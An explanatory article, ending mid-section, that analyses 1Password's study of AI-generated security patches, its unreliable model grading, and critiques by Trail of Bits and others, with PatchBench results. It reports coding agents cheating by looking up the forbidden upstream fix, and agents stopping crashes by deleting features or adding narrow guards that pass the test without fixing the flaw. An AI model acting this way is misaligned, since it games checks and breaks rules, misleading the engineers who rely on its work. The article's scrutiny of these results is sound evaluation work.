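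An *expected value* is an average of the possible outcomes in which each counts in proportion to its probability. To calculate it, one needs to know how good or bad each outcome is as well as how often it happens. The experiment measured only how often. The calculation below fills in the rest with letters, and treats leaving the software unpatched as zero:

- *V* is the benefit of closing the original vulnerability.
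- *B* is the cost of wrongly changing the software's behaviour.
- *N* is the cost of adding a new vulnerability.
- *F* is the extra cost of a patch that leaves the flaw open, compared with having no patch.

The five outcome rates then give:

expected value = 0.484*V* − 0.201*B* − 0.045*N* − 0.515*F*

The first number, 48.4%, covers S1, S2 and S4, which close the original flaw, and the last, 51.5%, covers S3 and S5, which leave it open.

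Suppose a new vulnerability is as bad as the old one, and a behaviour change does half as much harm. If a failed patch does no extra harm, since the flaw was already open, the expected value is positive, at about 0.34*V*. If a failed patch does as much harm as a successful one does good, the expected value is negative, at about −0.18*V*. The break-even point is *F* = 0.66*V*. Under these assumptions, the study's conclusion holds only if a failed patch is a good deal worse than no patch.

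A failed patch can do harm if a team believes it worked, because the team may then close the report, lift temporary protections such as a blocked port, and tell customers they are safe. A published patch also shows attackers which code to study, as the repeated Roundcube fixes suggest. A team loses very little from a failed patch if it keeps the report open and the port blocked until somebody has checked the patch.

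The benefit of closing the flaw also varies widely, because it depends on how likely an attack is before a better fix arrives. For most flaws, an attack in that time is unlikely. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and knows of attacks on only two of them. If a successful attack would cost a company $1 million and its chance of suffering one is 2 in 442, closing the flaw is worth about $4,500. Even if failed patches cost nothing, the expected value turns negative once the damage from a behaviour change exceeds about $10,000, which a broken feature in a busy product could easily cause. A particular company's chance of an attack could be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, or lower, since most companies don't run the affected software. For a flaw that criminals are already using, the chance is far higher, and the same patch could be well worth the risk.

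All six flaws in the study already had an upstream fix, and installing that fix would nearly always be better than asking a model to write another. An AI-written patch is most useful before the maintainers have published a fix, or for an old version they no longer support. In those cases, it can protect users until something better is available.

The claim that AI-generated patches have negative expected value is therefore reasonable for a company that automatically installs patches for complex flaws and never looks at them again. The study doesn't establish this for emergencies or for teams that treat patches as provisional.

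Human review would prevent many of these problems, but the researchers doubt that it saves much work on complex flaws. Wheeler quotes their argument that reviewers would spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code". They add that anyone who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could usually have written one. At the study's average rate, a reviewer would go through about four patches for each clean one. The argument is weaker when the reviewer has to study the flaw anyway, because a good patch still saves the work of writing and testing the change, and even a bad one may point to the relevant code. The study didn't time any reviewers, so it can't show which effect is larger.

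Bressers introduces the episode by saying that Hoodlet shares some "pretty scary details" but gives listeners hope at the end. The study offers some grounds for hope, since the richest prompts raised the success rate to about three in four and developers can control what they put in a prompt. According to the August abstract, language models can also be a powerful tool for repairing flaws at scale, provided they work under tight constraints and are overseen by engineers who know the code.

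1Password asked the companies behind the two models for advice on getting better patches. Anthropic replied that checking should rely on running the patched software instead of reading the code, and that experts in that software should be the final reviewers for now.

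## How reliable the grades were

The study's outcome rates come from the models' own grades, which the authors checked against a hand-graded sample. According to flyingpenguin, who cites section 2.8 of the paper, the automated grade matched the authors' grade 65.9% of the time. 1Password's announcement doesn't include this figure.

flyingpenguin takes it to mean that the graders were wrong one time in three. That would follow if the authors were right whenever they disagreed with a model. It also matters how many patches they checked, how they chose them and what they counted as a match, and flyingpenguin's account covers none of this.

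### What 65.9% agreement could mean

If a match meant choosing the same one of the five classes, two graders who assigned classes at random, in the proportions the study reported, would agree about 35% of the time. The 65.9% agreement is mediocre but well above chance. Some of the mismatches would also leave the headline failure rate unchanged. If the model assigned S3 and the authors assigned S5, the grades differed on whether the patch introduced a new vulnerability, but both counted as failures.

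If a match meant only agreeing on whether the patch was a clean fix, two random graders would agree much more often, because most patches aren't clean. Graders who each called 26% of patches clean at random would agree about 62% of the time (0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615), so 65.9% would be barely better than chance.

The sample size is a smaller concern. If 65.9% is a simple share, the sample had at least 41 patches, with 27 matches. A random sample of 41 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 for a sample of 400.

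The sample may not have been random, though, because Mierczuk and colleagues had their software flag patches for manual review when the two models put them in different classes. At least one model must be wrong about each of those patches, so a sample with many of them would make the models look less accurate than they were across all 6,080 patches.

### Copy Fail and the faulty answer key

The authors documented one grading failure in enough detail to count it. It concerns Copy Fail, the flaw in the Linux kernel.

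The flaw was in the code that lets programs use the kernel's encryption routines. When a program asked the kernel to decrypt a message, the kernel linked part of the program's input into the list of memory where it would write the output, so it could write to memory that it should only have read. Herbert Xu, a kernel maintainer, fixed this by going back to separate lists for input and output. Pellizzer (2026), in *[SRU][Q][PATCH v2 1/6] crypto*, submitted Xu's patch for Ubuntu. The patch deletes 126 lines and adds 34.

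The patched code counts how many pages (blocks of memory) a request needs, creates a list with that many slots, and fills the slots in a loop. Suppose a request needs exactly three pages and a fourth is waiting in the queue. The loop should stop after the third page, but it goes on to add an entry for the fourth, even though the request needs zero bytes from that page. The list has only three slots, so this off-by-one error overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

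The old code had avoided the problem by luck, because its check for skipping pages before a given starting point also skipped pages from which the loop needed nothing. Xu's patch removed that check along with the rest of the old design.

An automated kernel tester called syzbot then triggered the error. On April 3, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH] crypto*, replied to its report with a correction that makes the loop check for remaining bytes before it adds a page. Xu called the error "an old bug exposed by a recent change", and the recent change was almost certainly the Copy Fail fix. The error has its own entry in the public catalogue, and OSV's *CVE-2026-43078* (2026) lists its severity as 7.8, the same as Copy Fail's. Anyone who installed only the first patch therefore still had a serious flaw.

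All of this was public before the 1Password team began work on May 20. On April 30, Pellizzer (2026), in *[SRU][Q][PATCH v2 5/6] crypto*, submitted the correction in the same patch series as the fix. But according to flyingpenguin, the graders' answer key contained only Xu's first patch, so a model that made Xu's mistake matched the key.

Many did. The authors later compared each rewritten function with the corrected upstream fix, a check that needs no model's judgment, and flyingpenguin gives their counts:

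| Model that wrote the patch | Patches compared | Repeated the off-by-one | Graders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 400 | 129 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 383 | 119 | 10 |
| Both | 783 | 248 | 24 |

Nearly a third of the patches had the error, and the graders missed it nine times out of ten. The models were not allowed to see Xu's patch, so most of them presumably made the same mistake independently. The mistake is easy to make because the check that prevented the overflow looked like part of the code that had to be removed.

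Using two graders did not help here because both worked from the same faulty key and so erred in the same direction. Averaging cancels errors only when they run in opposite directions, as when one grader is ten points too generous and the other ten points too strict.

### What the missed bugs do to the rates

The study's 4.5% rate of new vulnerabilities is about 274 of the 6,080 patches. Adding the 224 that the graders missed gives 498, or about 8%. This rough estimate assumes that all 783 patches in the comparison were among the 6,080, and that the graders were right about the 274 they did report. It corrects for only one known bug in one of the six projects, so any other missed vulnerabilities would raise the rate.

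The graders missed the Copy Fail error at least partly because their answer key contained it, and nobody has reported a similar error in the other five keys. So it would be a mistake to assume that they caught only one new vulnerability in ten everywhere, which would put the true rate at about 46%.

The effect on the headline figures depends on how the graders had classified the 224 patches. If they had put all of them in S1, the share of clean fixes would fall from 26.0% to 22.3%, and the failure rate would rise from 53.9% to 57.6%. If they had already marked the patches as leaving Copy Fail open, neither figure would change, because the patches would only move from S3 to S5.

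Among patches for the Chrome flaw that had the right overall design, 38.5% to 41.9% only moved the mistake into a callback. All of these should have failed, but flyingpenguin reports that the graders marked many of them as clean.

Each piece of code in such a patch can look correct on its own. The danger is in the order of events, which can depend on what the user does. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-8512*, for example, an attacker had to persuade the user to make specific gestures in the browser.

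flyingpenguin doesn't say how many Chrome patches had the right design, so only a limit on the damage is possible. The two models made 1,080 attempts at the Chrome flaw. If every attempt had the right design, 41.9% of them moved the flaw, and the graders marked all of those as clean, about 450 of the supposed clean fixes would be bad. Together with the worst case for Copy Fail, this would bring the clean-fix rate down to about 15% and the failure rate up to 65%. The real effect must be smaller, since not every patch had the right design and the graders didn't pass all the bad ones.

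### How grading errors shift a rate

So far the known errors all make the patches look better than they were. To find out whether 26.0% is too high overall, one would also need to know how often the graders rejected good patches. Two quantities describe a grader's accuracy:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly clean patches that the grader marks as clean.
- *Specificity* is the share of all other patches that the grader correctly marks as not clean.

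The rate that the grader reports is then:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the clean patches that the grader recognised, and the second counts the bad ones it let through.

In an invented example, a grader checks 1,000 patches, of which 200 are clean. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, it correctly passes 160 of the clean patches and wrongly passes 80 of the 800 bad ones. It therefore reports a success rate of 24%, when the true rate is 20%. The grader overstates the success rate even though it is more accurate on bad patches than on clean ones, because there are four times as many bad patches.

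Somebody who knew both quantities could work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, an observed rate of 26.0% would mean a true rate of about 23%. With 60% and 95%, it would mean about 38%. Making this correction for the 1Password study would require the hand-graded sample broken down by class, showing how many patches the models passed and the authors failed, and how many the reverse.

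The 65.9% match rate can't replace that breakdown because it combines the two kinds of mistake. If a match meant agreeing on whether a patch was clean, the authors were always right, and the sample was representative, then out of every 1,000 patches, the graders would have marked 260 as clean and made 341 mistakes. The table shows three hypothetical ways to divide those mistakes between the two kinds.

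| Bad patches marked clean | Clean patches marked bad | Truly clean patches | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 121 | 161 | 16.1% |
| 170 | 171 | 261 | 26.1% |
| 50 | 291 | 501 | 50.1% |

In all three cases, the graders report 26.0% and agree with the authors 65.9% of the time. In the second case, the mistakes cancel out and the published figure is almost exactly right. At the extremes, the true rate could be as low as 8% or as high as 60%. If agreement meant matching the exact class, the direction of the error would be just as uncertain, because some of the 341 mistakes would have nothing to do with whether a patch was clean.

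The Copy Fail and Chrome cases suggest that the graders were too generous, but they come from looking for bugs in patches, which cannot reveal good patches that were rejected. Nobody has reported a search for wrongly rejected patches. There is reason to expect some, because the graders judged each patch against one upstream fix, and a flaw can have several good repairs. On the file server, the upstream fix might check the path of each requested file. Another sound patch might stop accepting file names and give each document a random number instead. A grader looking for a path check might fail that patch.

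Grading errors have affected at least one other experiment. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compares five models, using tests to grade their patches. After publishing the results, the author found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that took a different approach. Correcting these tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. The models' ranking stayed the same, but some differences between model families became statistically significant.

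### Differences survive better than levels

Grading errors do less damage to comparisons within the study. If the graders are equally accurate for two groups of patches, the formula gives:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so constant error rates in grading make a difference look smaller than it is. With the example's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the reported 49.8-point gap between correct and wrong guidance would mean a true gap of about 71 points. This supports flyingpenguin's view that the finding about bad advice holds even though the individual percentages may be wrong.

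The condition could fail if wrong guidance produces obviously wrong patches, which a grader would reject more reliably than the subtle failures that follow from good guidance. Some of the gap would then come from the grading, but only a very large difference in grading accuracy would produce all fifty points.

The same reasoning doesn't justify comparisons between the six vulnerabilities. Graders with a faulty key for Copy Fail and a sound one for, say, Exim are not equally accurate on both, so a difference between their published rates could come from the keys.

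### The dispute over publishing the headline

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes flyingpenguin, argues that the authors should not have published the headline figures. He writes that they knew by page 20 of their paper that the graders had undercounted new vulnerabilities and overcounted clean fixes. But they left the results tables unchanged and led the announcement with the same figures. The announcement mentions neither the 65.9% nor the two cases, and journalists who repeated it left out the same details.

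Ottenheimer also calls the figures disinformation. The European Commission's 2018 definition covers false or misleading information that is spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. A related code of practice excludes reporting errors. Ottenheimer thinks that exclusion can't apply to people who wrote the error down before they published, and he says he is filing a complaint under German unfair-competition law. As evidence of harm, he cites Adrian Sanabria, who advised against AI patching based on the study five days after it came out.

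Ottenheimer's accusation of deceit is weak. He knows about the 248 patches because the authors looked for them and published the count. They also released all the patches, so anyone can repeat the count. Someone trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to do either. The known errors also weaken his argument, because they make AI patches look safer than they were. Correcting them would have nearly doubled the reported rate of new vulnerabilities, which a company seeking a frightening headline would have wanted.

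Ottenheimer's complaint about the announcement is much stronger. Most people who repeat the 53.9% will never reach page 20, and one sentence in the announcement would have been enough to disclose that the models' grades often differed from the authors' own. He also overstates how prominent the 26.0% was in the paper. He writes that it appears in the abstract, but the abstract that 1Password published under the August title contains no percentages and refers only to "a low rate of successful patch generation".

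Hussain asked 1Password for a correction or a retraction, partly because of other mistakes in the paper, such as a passage that treats 2.8 as "roughly 4". When readers objected that the critics had no better figure, Hussain replied that one can show a claim is false without finding the true value. That is a fair reply for the 4.5%, because the paper's own count shows that it is too low. But the critics have shown only that the 26.0% is unreliable.

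1Password revised the paper in October, but the grades seem not to have changed. 山下 cites the revised edition and still gives 26.0% for clean fixes and 4.5% for new vulnerabilities. The company could have used a count it already had to correct the second figure, at least for Copy Fail.

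## Rerunning the exploits, and the dispute over the prompts

Rerunning a proof-of-concept exploit shows whether a patch blocks it, without a language model as judge. In its critique of September 15, Trail of Bits applied this test to the patches that 1Password had released. Wheeler reports that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the bug. 1Password had counted only 46.1% of patches as fixes (S1 and S2 together).

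### Which patches Trail of Bits counted

The 3,067 patches are about half of the dataset. According to thenote.app's *Trail of Bits Blog Note*, which summarises the company's posts, Trail of Bits left out attempts with wrong instructions and attempts in which the agent couldn't test its patch. Wheeler says it also left out patches where the agent seems to have used the upstream fix.

The design of the experiment makes it possible to check this description. Seven of the nine prompt templates don't order a wrong fix, and two of the three modes allow testing:

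7 prompts × 2 modes × 20 repeats × 6 vulnerabilities × 2 models = 3,360 attempts

That is 293 more than the 3,067 Trail of Bits counted, and cheating can account for the difference. 1Password flagged 400 attempts in which the agent looked up the upstream fix, nearly all of them in the two modes that allow testing. If agents cheated equally often under every prompt, about 311 of the 400 used the seven remaining templates. Subtracting those leaves 3,049, which is 18 short of Trail of Bits' count. So the 3,067 are almost certainly the attempts in which the agent could run the software, wasn't told to apply a wrong fix, and didn't cheat.

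Wheeler doesn't say whether Trail of Bits ran the exploits again or counted results that 1Password's software had already recorded. Counting recorded results would be just as good if the software ran the exploit itself, but weaker if an agent reported on its own work.

Many of the agents had instructions to stop once their patch passed this same test, so a high score is expected. It may be more surprising that 433 patches didn't block the exploit, even though their agents were free to test and weren't instructed to do the wrong thing. Some of those agents may not have had the exploit to test against.

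### How 86% and 46% can both be right

The five example patches for the file server, one for each class from S1 to S5, all block the researcher's original request for `../../etc/passwd` through the web page. A grader that only repeated that request would score them at 100%, but under 1Password's definitions, two of the five are fixes and only one is clean.

In the real dataset, the Spring AI patches that escape characters and the Copy Fail patches with the off-by-one error could pass the same kind of test.

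The 40-point gap comes partly from the stricter test and partly from the two figures covering different patches. Without the two misleading templates, the study's fix rate would rise from 46% to about 55%. Leaving out the mode that forbids testing would probably raise it further. If 40% of the patches from that mode closed the flaw, for example, the rate for the remaining patches would be about 63%. The other 23 points of the gap would then come from patches that blocked the exploit but that the graders rejected, rightly or wrongly, for leaving another route open or adding a new flaw.

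Trail of Bits doesn't offer the 86% as a repair rate. According to Wheeler, it calls the figure far too generous in its critique because blocking one exploit is not a full repair. thenote.app is less careful and presents the 86% as contradicting 1Password's headline.

Trail of Bits released a set of instructions for coding agents, called post-patch-validation, with its critique. An agent following them reproduces the original bug, tries other ways to trigger the failure, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. These checks are much stricter than the test behind the company's 86% figure.

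### Objections to the conditions

Trail of Bits objected to several aspects of how 1Password ran and graded the attempts. Some of these objections are easy to address with the released data, while others would need new work.

| Objection | Patches affected | How to correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompt templates order the wrong fix | 22% of attempts | Leave those patches out |
| One mode forbids building or running the software | A third of attempts | Leave those patches out |
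| Both models ran at default reasoning effort | All | Run new attempts at higher effort |
| Graders penalised intended changes in behaviour | Some of the 20.1% in S2 | Grade those patches again |

The experiment is a better model of an automated pipeline than of a developer working alongside an agent. In ordinary use, a developer who misdiagnoses a bug is often there to answer when the agent objects, but in the experiment the agent had to either follow the wrong instruction or depart from it without asking. The graders judged the patch, so an agent that applied the wrong fix and warned the developer about it would presumably get the same grade as one that gave no warning.

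The results from the no-testing mode are useful to developers who copy fixes from a chatbot, or whose program takes hours to build, as Chrome can. They are less relevant to coding agents, whose main advantage over a chatbot is that they can run a patch and correct it. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running them, which this mode forbids. Giving the mode a third of the weight in an average for coding agents is hard to justify.

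Wheeler and thenote.app both object to the use of default effort settings, but for different reasons. Wheeler says the models didn't use their highest settings, so the results may understate what they can do. According to thenote.app, the two models had different settings, which mainly affects comparisons between them. Wheeler's objection matters more for the headline result, but nobody can work out its effect from the existing data. Trail of Bits used patches from the same default settings, so its 86% figure has the same limitation.

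A grader that penalises a necessary change will put a clean fix in S2. thenote.app reports that Trail of Bits found graders that flagged valid fixes as regressions and accepted incomplete repairs. Unlike the Copy Fail and Chrome errors, wrongly flagged fixes make the patches look worse than they were, but thenote.app doesn't give a count of them. Moving patches from S2 to S1 could raise the clean-fix rate to at most 46.1% and would not change the 53.9%.

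### 1Password's reply

In its revised announcement, 1Password answers that the first phase of its research "modeled plausible developer constraints". It lists default tool settings, cost limits, and the possibility that a developer has the wrong root cause or fix in mind, but not the ban on testing.

The reply is a reasonable defence of including these conditions, but it is weaker on how much each one should count. The cost limit is also doubtful for flaws this serious. An attempt and its automated check cost $2 to $3, and a company would probably spend more to fix a flaw that lets strangers run commands on its mail server if that improved the patch.

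1Password partly accepts the criticism. It acknowledges that the constraints it chose may have limited what the agents could produce, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results.

### An average or a best case

The 53.9% is an average over a particular mixture of conditions, and its value depends on the mixture. The prompts show this most clearly. If *w* is the share of attempts with wrong instructions, the study's approximate rates give:

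fix rate = (1 − *w*) × 55% + *w* × 15%

In the experiment, *w* was 22%, which gives a rate of 46%. With models and patches of the same quality, the rate would be 53% if 5% of the prompts were wrong, and 35% if 50% were wrong.

The 86% figure comes from conditions closer to what a competent team would use, and it is a reasonable estimate of how often these agents can stop a known attack on a hard bug when they can test their work. It might be useful to a team that urgently needs temporary protection. But stopping the attack is only the first step of a repair, and the figure doesn't measure how many patches would be safe to merge.

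The share of clean fixes among the 3,067 patches would be a more useful figure, because it would combine the better conditions with the stricter standard. The published totals put an upper limit on it. The study's clean-fix rate of 26.0% corresponds to about 1,580 patches, which would be 52% of the 3,067 if all of them were in that group. The real share must be lower, because prompts with wrong instructions also produced some clean fixes.

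This limit depends on the models' grades, and it would rise if the graders rejected many good patches. Well-run agents could have cleanly fixed most of these bugs only if the graders were too harsh overall. Trail of Bits' exploit test can't show that they were, because it can't distinguish a clean fix from a fragile or partial one.

For a human comparison, thenote.app reports that in Trail of Bits' consulting work, 12.5% of developers' first fixes failed to fully resolve the problem. Those developers had detailed reports and expert reviewers. The closest figure in the 1Password study is the 51.5% of patches that left the vulnerability open.

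The comparison isn't fair, though it makes the models look about four times worse than people. 1Password deliberately chose difficult bugs, while a consulting firm's findings presumably include many easy ones. The developers also worked from an expert's description of the problem and weren't given deliberately false instructions. The 12.5% does show that models shouldn't be judged against a human failure rate of zero.

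flyingpenguin goes further and gives people a clean-fix rate of "zero for two". Ottenheimer bases this on the two projects where the August paper let him check the maintainers' first fix, Linux and the web server freenginx. Both fixes contained a new bug. Two cases that attracted attention because something went wrong can't provide a normal human success rate.

### Hussain's complaint about the scholarship

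Hussain had discussed the paper with other researchers when it came out, dismissed it as "slop" and moved on. She decided to speak up when she found that it had reached news coverage and companies' security plans. Her critique, published on September 22, grew out of a thread she had posted five days earlier in response to Trail of Bits. In it, she leaves the grading to others and examines whether the paper meets the standards of the research it resembles.

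Hussain's most serious complaint is that the paper overlooks earlier work. It cites 19 sources, most of them corporate blog posts, plus the webcomic XKCD, and claims that "very little prior work" exists in its specific area. Hussain names AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark for AI-written patches, as an obvious omission. She also names a paper from NDSS, an academic security conference, about common pitfalls in security research on language models. For comparison, she points to PatchBench, another benchmark from about the same time, whose paper cites 73 sources.

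A short bibliography doesn't make an experiment wrong, and Hussain herself calls the number of citations only a proxy for rigour. But readers who believe the claim about prior work will assume that there is little to compare the 26.0% with. Mierczuk and colleagues did know of some relevant research, since they based their prediction of a failure rate above 30% on studies from the previous year.

Her other, smaller examples include treating 2.8 as "roughly 4", calling comments from three industry colleagues "peer review", and mentioning only Trail of Bits engineers in an account of OpenAI's Patch the Planet, although the companies Calif and HackerOne also took part.

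None of these mistakes changes any patch's grade, but they are a reason to check the paper's other statements carefully, especially since Hussain found several of the mistakes by skimming. Unlike Ottenheimer, she doesn't say the authors acted in bad faith. She uses 1Password's products and wants independent researchers to test the claims of companies such as OpenAI, and she thinks this makes careful work more important.

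Several people in this dispute have a stake in it. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner on patching, and a case study in the August paper criticises two patches from their joint programme. 1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch its research lab. According to Hussain, all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where she also used to work.

### What changed on October 26

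1Password's revision moved the emphasis from the models to the information they receive. The main differences between the versions are:

| | August | October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the paper | *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* | *LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* |
| Headline for the research | "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review" | "How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities" |
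| Hypothesis | Failure rate above 30% | Success rate above 67% |
| Success with correct and wrong guidance | 65.0% and 15.2% | 31% and 15% |
| Definition of S2 | A fix that "alters application behavior" | A fix that makes "erroneous changes" to behaviour |
| Clean fixes overall | 26.0% | 26.0% |

The August headline in the table comes from the lab's own page at 1Password. The titles of the revised paper and announcement both include "complex" and "novel". Ottenheimer had complained that the original announcement used "complex" in its first paragraph but left it out of the title and the chart caption. The new title makes clear that the result doesn't cover simple bugs. It is still broader than the evidence, since it refers to patches from language models in general and the team tested only two models.

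The revised announcement opens with the 26.0%, then explains that the models had information "of mixed correctness". It next gives the rates for correct and wrong guidance, with the 53.9% further down. The chart caption also mentions the mixed prompts and the large differences between vulnerabilities. These additions make it much clearer that the headline rate is an average over different conditions.

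The emphasis on information quality is consistent with the strong effect of bad advice. But even when all the guidance was correct, more than two-thirds of the patches had something wrong with them.

The new definition of S2 partly addresses the complaint about intended changes. But the share of patches in S2 is still 20.1%, so the new wording doesn't seem to have changed how any patches were classified.

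The two hypotheses come from different kinds of document, the August paper and the October announcement, so the revision may not fully explain the contrast. SecurityBrief UK wrote in its coverage of the original release that the researchers had expected stronger results. The August material may therefore have included the more optimistic prediction, or something like it.

A note at the end of the revised announcement says that Hoodlet is an author of the August paper but not of the October updates, and gives no reason. Wheeler's guide cites the announcement under Hoodlet's name, while the revised version names only 1Password as its author. 山下 credits the revised paper to all three original authors, including Hoodlet. 1Password's link to the paper still uses the August title.

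Bressers released his interview with Hoodlet two weeks before the revision, so Hoodlet's comments apply to the August version. The podcast does not include the lower figure for correct guidance or 1Password's acknowledgement that its constraints may have held the agents back.

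## Patches that stop the crash but fail further tests

In Trail of Bits' test, 86% of patches blocked a known exploit. Several research groups have measured how many such patches also pass stricter tests. They run the patched program on many inputs, or run tests that the project's developers wrote, rather than asking a model if the patch looks right. In their results, between a third and nearly half of the patches that stop the known attack fail a further check.

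Much of this work uses *memory errors*, in which a C or C++ program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Patches for these errors are convenient to grade because a tool called a *sanitizer* can stop the program when an error occurs and print a report. The report includes the *crash stack*, a list of the functions that were running at the time. This list is often an agent's main clue to where the flaw is, but it can be misleading.

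### A crash far from its cause

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland began with SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 tasks that checks only that the original crash is gone. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. The researchers then examined what the patches did.

One task involves a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. A compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. Both must use the same method for passing arguments, the values that a function works on. Up to 14 arguments each go into their own slot, but the compiler packs 15 or more into an array, a list that fits in one slot.

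A certain kind of assignment adds two arguments to the ones the programmer lists, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when 13 are listed. It sets this limit correctly, but the check for packing compares the count with 14 instead. With 13 listed arguments, the total is 15 and the compiler leaves them unpacked. The virtual machine treats a count of 15 as meaning that the arguments are in an array, so it uses an ordinary value as the array's address, reads memory it shouldn't, and crashes. The crash stack shows only the virtual machine, although the mistake is in the compiler.

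mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the crash site, so that the virtual machine first makes sure that the value really is an array. This stops the reported crash, but other functions in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still triggers the error.

The agent's patch can also produce wrong results without crashing, which a grader that only reruns the original crash won't detect. If the first of the 15 arguments is the array `[2, 5]`, the new check accepts it, and the virtual machine continues as if the program had passed only the values 2 and 5.

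Codex often changed code near the crash. Across SEC-bench, 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. In 92 tasks, the developers fixed the bug outside the crash stack, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks changed a function on the stack and passed.

### Remembered fixes

A high score on old bugs can also come from memory. Shen and colleagues therefore measured how closely the agents' patches for SEC-bench resembled the historical ones. Their measure, DiffBLEU, combines four comparisons, each scored from 0 to 1:

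- *T* is the overlap in short sequences of code between the two patches.
- *K* is the same overlap, with extra weight for the language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`.
- *S* is the similarity in structure of the branches and loops around the change.
- *D* is the similarity in how values pass from one variable to another.

DiffBLEU = 0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

The measure ignores comments and the wording of error messages, so an agent can't disguise a copied fix by changing them. It also treats added and removed lines as different, since deleting a check is the opposite of adding one. The team counted any patch that scored above 0.75 as probably memorised. A patch with 0.9 on the first two comparisons and 0.6 on the other two would score 0.78.

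On average, 25% of the agents' patches were above that threshold. When the same models wrote patches from the relevant code alone, without an agent's tools, 11% were. Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix.

But an agent can also test its work, so it probably gets more patches right, and correct fixes for a simple flaw tend to look alike. In the image library OpenEXR, for example, Codex added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers had. It may have remembered the fix, but a competent programmer who had never seen it might well have written the same check. The team had people confirm that DiffBLEU recognises similar patches, but this doesn't establish why the patches are similar. The 25% could also be too low an estimate of memorisation, since a model can remember where a mistake is and still write its own correction.

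### How PatchBench tests a patch

To make both shortcuts harder, the team built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. It chose old vulnerabilities whose fixes were outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find where to make the fix just by reading the crash report. It then moved each flaw into a newer version of the same project by reversing the historical fix there. It also renamed variables, rearranged loops and made similar changes to the surrounding code so the old patch would no longer fit.

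The researchers also checked the answer key by hand. They dropped tasks where the historical patch had missed the root cause and removed unrelated changes from the remaining patches. In one rejected task, from the graphics library Skia, the patch had only changed how the program interpreted test inputs, so the original input no longer caused a crash but the flaw remained. A similar check might have caught the error in 1Password's answer key for Copy Fail.

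Agents received the sanitizer report, the proof of concept, and commands to build the program and rerun the crash. Their instructions were to fix the root cause. They had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task, or $20 for one system that runs four groups of agents at once.

To grade the patches, the team used *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating large numbers of inputs to see how a program reacts. Some of the inputs crashed the vulnerable program but not the correctly patched one, so they were further ways to trigger the same flaw. Others crashed neither version. For the file server, the first group would contain other requests for forbidden files, and the second would contain ordinary downloads. A patch had to meet four conditions:

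- None of the crashing inputs still causes a memory error.
- None of the harmless inputs causes a new one.
- The program gives the same output on harmless inputs as the correctly patched version.
- The program passes every unit test (a small test of one part of the code) that the correctly patched version passes.

### From 83% to 45%

Shen and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and model, including three systems from the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge. The table shows four of the 11. OpenHands is an open-source program for running coding agents.

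| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all known crashing inputs | Met all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Judging by the original crash alone inflates the average success rate by a factor of 1.83. It can also misrank agents. GPT-5 looks far better than Gemini 3.5 Flash in the first column but slightly worse in the last.

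About 17 of the 38 points between the first and last averages come from patches that left another route to the flaw open. The other 21 come from patches that stopped every known crash but changed the program's behaviour on harmless inputs or broke a unit test. About 96% of patches caused no new memory errors on the harmless inputs.

For 67 of the tasks, no agent produced a working patch, so even someone who could always pick the best of the 11 patches would fix only 69% of the flaws. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15. The team kept reasoning effort at medium throughout, so these results don't show whether 1Password's default effort settings limited its agents' performance.

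The most common mistake was what 1Password called tunnel vision. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 only added a guard near the place named in the report. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one list just before the program would have written past its end, but other inputs carried the same bad values to different lists and still caused an overflow. These results support 1Password's finding, and their grading didn't depend on a model's judgment.

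Agents also stopped crashes by removing the feature that crashed. One agent prevented an overflow in the network-analysis tool nDPI by deleting all the code that extracted details from encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid input.

PatchBench's grader makes mistakes too. The researchers checked patches by hand and found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed still left part of the root cause in place, which would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%. They also looked for good fixes that the grader had rejected. Eighteen Codex patches had failed only because their output differed from the reference, and none of them was a good fix.

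### Attacking the patch again

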